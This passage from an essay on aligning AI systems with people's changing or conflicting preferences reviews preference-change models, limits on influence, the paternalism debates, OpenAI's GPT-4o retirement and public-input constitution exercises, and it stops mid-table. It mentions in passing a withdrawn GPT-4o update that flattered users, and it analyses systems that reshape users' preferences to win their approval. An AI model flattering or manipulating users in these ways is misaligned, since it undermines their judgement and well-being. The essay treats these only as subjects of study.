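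The runner probably valued fitness all along, whereas Deborah's approval would come from an attachment that the decision created. Approval is good evidence for a decision only if people would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose 95% of users approve of a change that is good for them and 20% approve of one that is bad. If both kinds of change are equally common, a user's approval raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to about 83%. If the system is so good at winning people over that 90% approve of the bad changes too, approval raises the probability only to about 51%.

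Requiring approval both before and after would block the nudge towards adoption, but Pettigrew argues that this test fails too, because it would also block the coach, whose client objects at first.

Another approach is to ask how the change came about. Franklin and colleagues argue that people care how their preferences form, as well as which ones they end up with. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by learning about music but not through subliminal messages. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he considers spending more time with a friend who has the balance right. If he comes to enjoy joking, his approval will carry more weight than Bob's, because he wanted the change and understood how it would happen. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent this difference directly, since its reward functions don't score changes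 from one reward function to another.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A change is legitimate if the person's later answers reflect well-formed preferences. To apply the distinction, a designer needs to know what caused the change, and records of choices alone may not show this.

### Putting limits on change

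Some researchers have since proposed rules for how a system may change people, instead of choosing one self to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back from the end.
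- The system's influence on the person's preferences should stay within set limits.
- Factual errors that shape those preferences should not grow.
- The system should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

The second constraint, reflective endorsement, relies on the person's final preferences, so by itself it has the same weakness as final reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse everything that had happened to him. The rule about factual errors would protect him if the theories were false, but it would not protect Pettigrew from the nudge towards adoption, which need not involve any false belief. Pettigrew's protection would depend on the limits on influence.

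Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing a person's expected preferences with those they would have under a baseline policy. They limit this difference at each step and its total over all steps. They intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls only the distance from the baseline. With a limit of 0.2, a system could shift someone by 0.19 overnight but never by 0.3, even over ten years. The total also grows for as long as a change lasts, so a permanent love of reading could exceed the second limit while a brief, harmful obsession stayed within it.

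The baseline matters just as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, who may need to change a great deal. They describe their constraints, which they haven't tested, as one possible set that reflects normative choices. Under their proposal, a designer must decide and state how much influence is acceptable.

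### Simulating assistants that hold people to their past

Limits on a system's influence could also keep people's values from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people with personal AI assistants in a changing society. The model represents each person's values as a point, V, in a 60-dimensional space. The assistant's estimate of those values, M, is based on the person's past. A third point, E, represents the values that work best in current social conditions, and it moves over time.

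In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant, two equations describe the changes:

Rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate, w is how quickly the person adapts to society, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If E moves at a steady speed v, the assistant's estimate eventually trails the person by v/λ. The assistant's pull holds the person back, so the person trails E by (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

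The table applies this formula to the simulation's default settings, v = 0.002 and w = 0.05. The person's own utility is exp(−2 × distance²), where distance is the gap between V and E.

| Pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Distance behind society | Person's own utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.987 |

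Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, a stronger pull always lowers overall utility, which includes how well the assistant does when it acts for the person. In the simulations, populations with a stronger pull also took longer to recover from sudden social changes. After an extreme change, people under a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, because each assistant still matched its user's outdated values. An assistant that updates faster reduces the harm (last row), though Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth.

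The result follows largely from how the model defines utility. People have higher utility the closer their values are to E, so an assistant that pulls them towards their past values lowers their utility by moving them away from E. Somebody who keeps their old values and is content with their life still loses utility if society's values change. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish good social change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that holding on to past values might protect people when the change is harmful.

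They also suggest that their theorem shows what happens when a system gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones, contrary to Pettigrew's proposal. The connection is loose, because E is a standard outside the person, whereas Pettigrew would average the values of the person's own selves. The simulations give designers a reason to keep updating an assistant's model of its user's values if the changes in those values are welcome. If the assistant caused the changes, faster updating would soon lead it to serve preferences it had produced, such as those of Bob the conspiracy theorist.

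## The paternalism objections and the replies to them

None of the methods for handling inconsistent preferences runs without a designer's judgement about which choices to discard, what to call a bias or how much weight a past self should get. One defence of designers who make these judgements for the user's benefit is that nobody can avoid making them. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, tells opponents of paternalism that some "choice architecture", meaning the way options are arranged when people choose, is inevitable, because no website lacks a design. In its boldest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

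1. The person's choices or statements conflict.
2. The system must do something.
3. Whatever it does favours one of the conflicting preferences.
4. Designers may therefore choose whatever they judge best for the person.

Sunstein does not draw this conclusion. He uses the point to answer people who object to all steering, and he wants designers to be guided by people's own judgements.

### From "someone must choose" to "designers may choose"

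The first premise already contains a judgement, which in the free-hour case is the designer's view that the hour is irrelevant.

The second premise, that design is inevitable, is true of fewer decisions than it seems. The system has to show something when the user opens it, but it doesn't have to send a reminder at nine in the evening or hide an activity. Something has to go at the top of the list, so the system can put either reading or a series there, but that doesn't justify removing the series. Coercive paternalists such as the philosopher Sarah Conly think that designers and governments should sometimes remove options, because people's mistakes can ruin their lives. Their case depends on whether removing an option does more good than harm, and the inevitability of design doesn't strengthen it.

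The third premise is true of a design's effects but not of its purpose. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers tend to take more of whatever is there. Oliver (2024) reports Robert Sugden's view in *On choice inconsistency* that the owners may put cake there because doing so is more profitable, for example if cake goes stale sooner than fruit. Their decision affects what customers eat, but they didn't make it for the customers' good. Designers may be unable to avoid influencing choices, but they can avoid paternalism by ordering the options by price, by date or at random.

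A designer who knows that a certain order will harm users is still responsible for that harm if a coin toss produced the order. Once the effects are known, ignoring them is also a decision. But taking them into account doesn't mean that the designer's opinion of them should prevail.

Even if someone must choose, it doesn't follow that designers may choose as they judge best. Suppose a taxi passenger gives the driver two different addresses and falls asleep. The driver has to go somewhere and may reasonably pick the address that seems more likely to be right, but he may not take her to a gym because he thinks she needs the exercise. To conclude that designers may choose as they judge best, we would need to add that they can tell what is best, that being right about it gives them the authority to decide, and that they will act on that judgement instead of their own interests.

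### Whether inconsistency is a mistake

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that conflicting choices show that anything has gone wrong. In their book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), they argue that people discover what they want by trying things, so expecting them to have a finished ranking is as unreasonable as expecting an entrepreneur to have a complete business plan on the first day. They also use an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice's preferences form a cycle even though he has a sensible reason for each. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because home is more relaxing, Rome to mountaineering because he likes culture more than nature, and mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks climbing is braver.

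Grüne-Yanoff (2021), in *Boosts*, replies that Maurice's preferences don't form a cycle. For Maurice, staying at home when he could have gone climbing is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. If we describe the options as he sees them, his ranking is transitive. Rizzo and Whitman object that we could excuse any cycle this way. Grüne-Yanoff answers that there is a fact about how Maurice compared the options, and that if he never drew this distinction, his preferences are irrational. An observer may find it hard to establish that fact. A designer would have the same difficulty finding out whether the free-hour user sees reading at night and reading in the morning as different activities.

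Grüne-Yanoff mainly objects that Rizzo and Whitman leave no room for mistakes. If people may change their goals at any time and hold goals that contradict one another, there is no standard for calling a choice wrong, and whatever people choose is best for them. Rizzo and Whitman say that people can make serious errors, and they judge behaviour by whether people achieve their goals. But whether people achieve their goals depends partly on luck. Two people who ignore the same avalanche warning make the same decision, even if only one of them dies.

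He argues that people need consistency for their own purposes. Someone who keeps abandoning plans just because the moment to act has arrived can't complete any long project, may come to feel powerless, and is hard for others to cooperate with. This is a better argument than an appeal to the axioms of economics because it explains why the person should care about being consistent.

Grüne-Yanoff objects to changes of preference that result only from a shorter delay, and it is less clear that this objection applies to the free-hour user. A user who chooses to read during a free hour in the morning, and to watch a series during one in the evening, hasn't abandoned a plan. If the user resolved at breakfast to read at nine that evening and then watched a series instead, the objection might apply, but the user could reply that they were also more tired by then.

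Rizzo and Whitman have a further argument that doesn't depend on whether inconsistency is irrational. When somebody shows two sets of preferences, they write, "To choose one over the other is simply a non sequitur." Grüne-Yanoff finds their example convincing. Oliver illustrates the problem with a well-known experiment in which the median selling price for a coffee mug was twice the buying price. The prices are equally compatible with owners growing too attached to their mugs and with buyers not appreciating a mug until they have one.

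This defeats any argument that a conflict between preferences is enough to justify correcting them, but a designer may have other evidence. Oliver accepts that an outsider can correct obvious misunderstandings, such as mistaking a box of peaches for a box of bananas. But the misunderstanding justifies that correction, and would justify it equally well if the person's choices had all been consistent.

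### What an outsider would need to know

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) accept for the sake of argument that behavioural economists are right about people's biases, and ask whether policymakers could know enough to correct them. They compare this problem to the economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning, that a planner could run an economy well only with knowledge scattered among millions of people. Rizzo and Whitman list six things that a paternalist would have to know or allow for, and the table applies them to the free-hour user.

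| What the paternalist must know | What this means in the free-hour case |
|---|---|
| The person's true preferences | Whether reading or a series is better for the user in the evening |
| How strong each bias is | On how many of the thirty evenings the user would have read without it |
| What the person already does about it | Whether the user makes up for the evenings by reading at lunch |
| How different biases interact | Whether one mistake cancels another |
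| Whether help weakens self-control | Whether the user will stop making their own plans once the system makes them |
| How people differ | Whether other users with the same record want the same thing |

Correcting only one of a user's mistakes can make their choices worse. Suppose a user overestimates how good a novel will be by 25% but gives future enjoyment 20% too little weight. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the two mistakes cancel out, and the user reads the right amount. A system that corrected only the user's impatience would make them read too much.

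Differences between people can have a similar effect. Suppose 100 users have identical records, and an evening reading prompt gives 2 points of benefit to each user who wants to read more but makes every other user 3 points worse off. If 60 users want to read more, the gains and losses are both 120 points and cancel out. If 70 do, the prompt produces a net gain of 50 points, and if 50 do, a net loss of 50. A designer whose estimate is off by ten users could therefore do net harm while expecting to do good.

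Grüne-Yanoff agrees that this is a serious problem for many nudges. For example, Save More Tomorrow asks people to commit now to saving more next year, which many find easier than saving more today. A policymaker who enrols someone in the programme may not know that he expects a large inheritance, or that he has his own way of controlling his spending, which the programme might disrupt. But Grüne-Yanoff denies that the problem rules out every intervention, because researchers can sometimes identify the error and its cause, and because policymakers can also use "boosts", which train people in a skill and leave them to decide when to use it.

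One boost teaches people to convert percentages into numbers of cases. A drug that cuts deaths from 10 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000 reduces them by 20%, which sounds impressive, but it saves only 2 people in 1,000. People who learn this conversion can use it for any drug. A policymaker can offer the training after concluding only that some people sometimes overestimate benefits stated as percentages, whereas using a nudge requires confidence that the people it affects are making that mistake. With a boost, people decide for themselves whether to attend, accept what they learn and apply it, and they can draw on knowledge that nobody else has.

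Boosts reduce how much a designer needs to know, but Grüne-Yanoff concedes that people may be wrong about which skills they need. Boosts also take effort, so those who would benefit most may not sign up. For the free-hour user, it isn't obvious which skill to teach. Teaching the user to make plans and stick to them would favor the morning preference, while a course on enjoying one's evenings without guilt would work against it.

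The knowledge problem also counts against doing nothing. A designer who can't tell whether the reading prompt is an improvement can't tell whether the current design, which somebody also chose, is any better. Rizzo and Whitman conclude that paternalist policies should not be presumed to improve welfare. This is a strong reason not to add a new tax or ban, but it gives less guidance when every available design influences what people choose.

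### Better off, as judged by whom?

Thaler and Sunstein answer the charge that designers impose their own values by saying that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which has better information about the roads than the driver does but lets the driver set the destination. He calls this a paternalism of means and says the standard is meant to discipline that paternalism.

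The standard works well in some of Sunstein's examples. Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor sends him reminders. Ted wants to stop smoking and does so when the government requires disturbing pictures on cigarette packets. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards.

Mary is a harder case because she has no settled view about health insurance. If she is automatically enrolled in a cheap plan with limited cover, she likes it and keeps it. If she is instead enrolled in an expensive plan that covers more, she likes that one too. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation, and will agree with his doctor whichever way the doctor presents the risks. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't give a single answer for Mary or Thomas. It only rules out options that they would dislike once they had them.

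Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, sees a more basic problem. Thomas might agree to the operation after the doctor stresses its benefits, then, just before surgery, read a website that stresses its risks and wish he had refused. His judgement depends on the context, so the doctor can't use it to decide which context to put him in. The same problem arises with the free-hour user, who might welcome a reading prompt when asked in the morning but resent it when it arrives.

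For cases like these, Sunstein suggests finding out what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice, or investigating people's welfare directly. The first method at least relies on people's choices, though not Mary's. The second requires a theory of welfare, and if designers enrol Mary in the expensive plan because their theory values security, they have chosen her ends as well as the means. The standard therefore protects people from ends paternalism much less when their judgements conflict than when they agree.

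How much this matters depends on how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that the question covered every area of life and began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that let gamblers lock their own accounts, and about 3,000 did so each week. That is roughly 0.1% of users a week, or at most 6% a year if nobody used it twice. But some gamblers may not know about the button, and others may want to stop but be unable to press it, so the figure probably understates how many have a problem.

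The distinction between means and ends is also less firm than the GPS comparison suggests, and Bernheim's rule of correcting only indirect judgements depends on it too. Sunstein asks in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) how anyone could tell means from ends. Bernheim's character Norma chooses a box because she wants an apple, but perhaps she wants the apple as a good snack, and a good snack as part of a good day. If her only real end is a good life, almost everything she chooses is a means to it, and a designer could overrule nearly all of her choices while claiming to respect her ends.

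Sunstein proposes a "working presumption" that outsiders should treat people as the best judges of their own well-being, as long as they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. Regulators could set this presumption aside if people were risking early death or serious illness for something not worth it on any plausible account of welfare. This exception goes beyond means paternalism, as Sunstein acknowledges. It might justify a seatbelt law, but it doesn't help designers with the free-hour user, because a reasonable person could spend the evening on either activity. The presumption doesn't help them either, because whether the user is "sufficiently free of bias" at nine o'clock is in dispute.

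A different objection is that steering people is disrespectful even when it makes them better off. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks what becomes of our self-respect if other people manipulate our choices for what may really be our own good. *Misconceptions about nudges* replies that nudges preserve freedom of choice, and that labels, warnings and reminders make people better able to choose. This reply is convincing for a calorie label, which people can read and ignore, but less so for an unannounced change in the order of suggestions, which users can't easily reject if they don't know about it.

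Sunstein also points out that people sometimes prefer not to choose. If the free-hour user finds the nightly decision tedious and asks the system to make it, a system that keeps asking every night overrides the user's wishes. Delegation gives the designer authority, but only over what the user delegated.

### Whose ideals people impose on others

Oliver suspects that planners who feel sure which of two conflicting preferences is right often assume that other people share their own. In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) ran an experiment on how people decide what to prevent others from choosing. They assigned 303 participants in Cologne to be "Choice Architects", who decided which options would be available to later participants, the "Choosers". Each option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later, and options that paid more on the day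 paid less in total. The table shows one of the menus and how often the Choice Architects withheld each option.

| Paid today | Paid in six months | Total | Withheld by |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | €15 | 5.3% |
| €2 | €9 | €11 | 14.5% |
| €4 | €2 | €6 | 31.4% |

Ambuehl and colleagues designed the experiment to rule out other reasons for withholding an option. Choice Architects could write to the Chooser or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't have to remove an option to express an opinion about it. Their pay didn't depend on what they withheld. Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare them any temptation.

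Many participants restricted the Choosers anyway. About 45% removed options only to enforce some minimum of patience, while 38% never removed any. When participants restricted a Chooser, they said it made the Chooser better off in 65% of cases and worse off in 26%.

One possible motive is to protect people from the pull of immediate money. If so, restrictions should become less common when the early payment is no longer immediate. Ambuehl and colleagues tested this by delaying both payments by a week. Participants choosing for themselves became more patient, taking €0.31 less of the early money on average, and they expected Choosers to become more patient too. But they restricted Choosers at least as much as before. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, not just of giving in to temptation.

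Ambuehl and colleagues compared two ways people might use themselves as a guide when choosing for others. A designer who watches too much television and regrets it might hide series from users to save them from the same mistake. A designer who happily reads every evening might hide series because they think reading is the better way to live. The designers who choose series most often would restrict them most in the first case, while those who choose reading would do so in the second. The experiment supported the second pattern, since more patient Choice Architects imposed more patience on others. The researchers had recorded the Choice Architects' own choices online three to six days earlier, using differently structured questions, to reduce the chance that participants were just trying to look consistent.

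The participants also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. Patient participants imposed stricter limits than impatient ones, yet both groups expected their limits to affect Choosers about equally often. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the interventions were misguided even by the participants' own aims. The pattern extended to real policies, as lighter drinkers more strongly supported raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

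The participants seem to have given some weight to what Choosers wanted. In another part of the experiment, they learned how a Chooser had described himself. On average, they allowed an impatient Chooser €0.31 less in early money if he said he often regretted his decisions than if he said he was happy being impatient. Some of the restrictions are also easy to defend. Anyone who takes the last option in the table gives up €13 in six months' time to get €4 today, and few people would later be glad they had done so.

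The participants weren't professional designers, the sums were small, and they removed options, which is more drastic than reordering a list. Designers who study their users might do better. Still, the experiment removed the financial motives that people usually blame for bad paternalism, and participants imposed their own ideals anyway. A designer who feels certain that the free-hour user "really" wants to read should therefore ask how much of that certainty comes from the user rather than from the designer's own ideals.

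### When the designer is a company

Most of this debate is about governments, whereas the free-hour system would probably belong to a company. Some of the objections are weaker against a company. A company that records each user's behaviour can adapt to differences between people better than a law can, and it can test a design on a few users before giving it to everyone. But even with more records, the company can't tell which of a person's preferences is the true one. A mistake can also spread quickly, and even a default that suits 99% of 100 million users is wrong for a million of them.

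A company's financial interests make other objections stronger. The participants in Cologne had nothing to gain from the options they withheld, but a company that earns money from evening viewing gains whenever the user picks a series. The company might say it is only respecting the user's choices, but Rizzo and Whitman's argument counts against that defence too. If the data don't show which preference is true, the company can't claim that the data favour the series.

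Oliver opposes paternalism but thinks governments may stop companies from using behavioural techniques to manipulate customers. He compares manipulation to other harms that one party does to another, so preventing it doesn't require the government to decide what is good for the customer. By Oliver's account, Sugden would forbid deception and the obstruction of competitors, but would let sellers use psychological cues to attract customers. Oliver would leave it to public discussion to settle which cues are acceptable, and the cafeteria's placement of cake at the front of the counter could turn out to be unacceptable.

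Whether the term "paternalism" fits also depends on how visible the design is and how easily users can leave. Sugden objects to calling a GPS device paternalistic, because drivers choose to use it, as they might hire a mechanic or a gardener. By the same reasoning, somebody who picks an app because it promotes reading has hired an adviser, and has no grounds for complaint when it suggests a novel. This reasoning works if users know what the app is trying to do and can stop using it without losing much. Users usually can't see how a recommender system scored the options it left out, whereas customers at a food counter can see where the cake is.

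OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o shows how these considerations can support different decisions. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update that made the model flatter users. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they relied on the older model for work and others because they missed its warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

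OpenAI's decision to retire an old model can reasonably be defended. Companies often discontinue products, and keeping an old model running takes money and staff. If that was the reason, the decision wasn't paternalistic, because OpenAI wasn't claiming to know what was good for its users. OpenAI also had reason to be wary of their enthusiasm, since users' approval of a chatbot that flatters them is weak evidence that it is good for them.

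The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o also have a case. The 0.1% of daily users who still chose it amount to 100,000 people for every 100 million, and that share understates demand because people without a subscription couldn't choose the model. More importantly, its most committed users had consistent preferences. They said they wanted GPT-4o, picked it when they could, in some cases paid for it, and still wanted it six months later. Anyone who defends the retirement as being for these users' own good can't appeal to conflicting data and would need evidence that the model was harming them. The problems with the April update aren't such evidence, because OpenAI had already withdrawn that version.

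OpenAI also didn't have to pick one model for everybody, since it had offered subscribers both for six months. People who preferred GPT-4o could leave ChatGPT, but they couldn't keep using the model, because OpenAI hadn't released it for others to run. A longer notice period would have helped those who needed time to move their work to another model, but not those who valued GPT-4o for itself.

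## Who should decide, and by what procedure

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the people who relied on it could protest but had no part in the decision. Someone also has to set the free-hour system's rule for choosing between the user's morning and evening preferences. That could be the user, the people such systems affect, the public, or the company that built the system.

### Leaving it to the user

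The user is the obvious candidate, since it is their free hour. A system can let users decide through settings or by asking them when their wishes are unclear. Asking works well when a conflict comes from missing information, as with the traveller who forgot to rule out long layovers. It works less well here because the user's answer depends on when the system asks, so the designer settles the outcome by choosing the time.

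In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that chatbot providers offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next answer. One of their examples is a person who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply "they're probably just busy" may be reasonable each time, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the situation honestly. Ratings of single answers would never reveal this.

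Users would pick a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. A chatbot that disagrees would have to give a brief reason based on the user's stated goals or on evidence, and the user could overrule the chatbot, change the goal or switch roles. Providers would contact consenting users days or weeks later to ask whether they had regrets and how they were progressing towards their goals.

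Developers could turn this into a training signal in several ways. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score single answers for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Training a model to predict how a conversation will turn out takes more, and comparing whole conversations by how much regret people later report takes the most.

Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI systems but were no better off for it. This is a reason to doubt that current chatbots serve users well, but it doesn't show that the proposed mode would do better.

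At nine in the evening, a concierge would put on the series, a collaborator would ask what the user hoped to get from the hour, and a coach would mention the novel. A user who picks the coach at breakfast can switch to the concierge at night, which brings back the original conflict. Measuring regret doesn't resolve that conflict either. The user may regret the series when asked at breakfast and the novel when asked at bedtime, so the timing of the question can determine which activity looks better. Anderson and colleagues accept that an opt-in mode can still be somewhat paternalistic, because defaults, labels and framing steer people, and they want providers to audit these choices.

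In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Robert Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the options they give people, so nobody has to find out what the user really wants. A larger set of options is better for a person than a smaller set contained in it, however often that person's preferences change. The three free-hour activities can form seven menus, and the criterion ranks 12 of the 21 possible pairs of menus. It ranks reading and series together above series alone, but it can't compare reading and series with series and videos.

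By this standard, the system should offer all three activities. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would let a designer drop short videos, because the user always prefers a series, but Sugden's would require keeping them in case the user ever wants one. Sugden's criterion also favors a subscription that the user can cancel each month over the same subscription at the same price for a fixed year, because the user can still keep the monthly one for the whole year. The designer doesn't have to decide whether the morning or the evening preference is the true one.

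The criterion doesn't help designers choose the order of suggestions, though. If every activity is one tap away, the menu is the same whichever comes first, even though the order affects what people pick. For a setting that blocks series for the evening, whether the user gains or loses opportunities depends on when we count them, because offering the setting at breakfast adds an option then, but using it removes one at night.

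The user could instead say which preference should guide the system, but these meta-preferences may conflict too. Suppose the user says at breakfast, "Follow what I want in the morning," and at nine, "Follow what I want now." The designer could ask which instruction should count, but the answer might again depend on the hour, and so might the answer to every later question. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a related objection in 1975 to Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will, which relies on people's desires about their own desires. Watson asked why these higher-order desires should have special authority, since they are desires too. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a similar point about economists who use meta-preferences to correct preferences.

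This regress can sometimes be avoided, because people who give inconsistent answers about an activity may still consistently accept a rule about it. The user might agree, both at breakfast and at nine, to read on weekdays and watch series at weekends. A system could propose such rules at both times and adopt one only if the user accepted it twice. The designer would be assuming that agreement across the day carries authority, but that is a much weaker assumption than trusting one time of day over another. If the user accepts no rule at both times, the system still needs a fallback that the user hasn't supplied.

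Leaving the decision to users also assumes they can judge the alternatives, but Ellis and Huang's participants did little better than chance at picking the agent that predicted them best.

### Standards that fit the system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. On this view, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about but has no authority of its own. The paper therefore recommends that developers build each system to meet standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

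Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already train systems to meet standards to some extent, even if they describe it as learning preferences. Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually judge which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would enjoy more. If so, an annotator who gives the same answer two different scores has tried twice to apply a standard. We can then ask which score fits the standard better, and give reasons, instead of asking which one reveals the annotator's true preference.

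On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one context holds in another. When options can't be compared, it helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It can put someone's values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, for example by discouraging a user who wants to hurt somebody out of anger.

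For the free-hour user, two parts of this account conflict. If reading a novel and watching a series can't be compared, a good assistant should present both fairly and leave the choice to the user, who will pick the series at nine. If the user values learning and the series is only a passing wish, the assistant has a reason to favour the novel. The 120 recorded choices fit both descriptions, so a designer still has to decide between them.

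Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. Each standard should be justifiable to all of them on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. They expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, just as drivers with different destinations can accept the same speed limit. Companies could accept such standards out of self-interest, since everyone would gain from avoiding conflict.

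If negotiations fail, a designer could use the standards that people would hypothetically agree on. But somebody has to work out what those standards are, and a designer who thinks reading is the better way to spend an evening may imagine negotiators who think so too, much as the patient participants in Cologne expected others to choose as they did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that disagreement does little harm when a system barely affects anyone else, because each party can run its own system for its own goals. The free hour is such a case, so their answer would leave the decision to the user, whose own goals conflict.

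Negotiated standards could still help limit the company. Viewers, publishers and streaming services might never agree on how people should spend their evenings, but they could agree that a service shouldn't present a paid promotion as personal advice.

The law already sets some standards for people who act on behalf of others. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers how the duties of fiduciaries, such as trustees, could guide systems that serve several people. One such duty is impartiality between beneficiaries. If we treat the morning user and the evening user as two beneficiaries, a system that always suggested a series at night would be favouring one of them. To be impartial, it could suggest the novel on some evenings and a series on others. The duty doesn't specify how many evenings each should get, and the analogy is loose, because beneficiaries are usually separate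 people who can each complain about a trustee.

### A fair public procedure

Gabriel wants machines to follow principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. He argues that nobody should try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because even someone who had found it couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagreed.

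People with different beliefs might already agree on some principles. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights reduce suffering. Another way to find fair principles is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel suggests that people in this position would want AI systems to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. People could also discuss principles and vote on them. A vote can give principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone can't, because people have actually endorsed them.

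None of this determines what the free-hour system should suggest. Human rights don't cover the choice between a novel and a series. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know whether they would be the morning or evening user, might want to protect whichever stood to lose more, but they would need a way to compare the losses. The principle of human control is more useful because it supports giving the user a setting.

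Gabriel recognises that it is hard to get from broad principles to decisions. He cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents agreed on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but disagreed about what these meant and how to apply them. He wants a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, produces detailed guidance, includes everyone willing to cooperate and yields principles that last. It should also allow for the possibility that most people are wrong, as they have been about serious injustices.

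AI companies have tried small versions of such a process. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the participants as roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography. The participants used Polis, an online platform for group deliberation, to vote on proposed rules and add their own. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the results became 75 principles, which Anthropic compared with the 58 it already had. The two lists agreed in some areas and differed in others.

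Anthropic then trained a model on the public's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that this model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's list, and performed equally well on other tasks. This is evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but it doesn't show that the public now decides which principles Anthropic's models follow. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said that their constitution now included one principle from the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

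OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI found that they largely agreed with the document, and it adopted some changes where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, puts the agreement at 80%, says that participants were originally from more than 50 countries, and mentions changes to the guidelines on political content.

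If researchers picked 1,000 Americans at random, they could estimate the share who support a rule to within about 3 percentage points. But if the 1,000 people come from 50 countries, there are only 20 from each on average, and the margin of error for a sample of 20 is about 22 points. Such a survey can show what its participants think overall, but not whether people in one country strongly object.

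Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why designers can't leave their ethical decisions entirely to the public. Anyone who sets up a procedure for consulting the public must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The procedure can't settle these questions, because somebody has to set it up before it can produce an answer. Baum compares this to the history of voting in the United States, where women gained the vote only when men voted to give it to them.

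| Decision | A vote on the free-hour system | Anthropic's exercise (2023) | OpenAI's exercise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Users alone, or their families too | About 1,000 American adults | More than 1,000 people worldwide |
| Measurement | Ask at breakfast, ask at night, or watch what people do | Votes on proposed rules, plus rules that participants added | A survey compared with the Model Spec |
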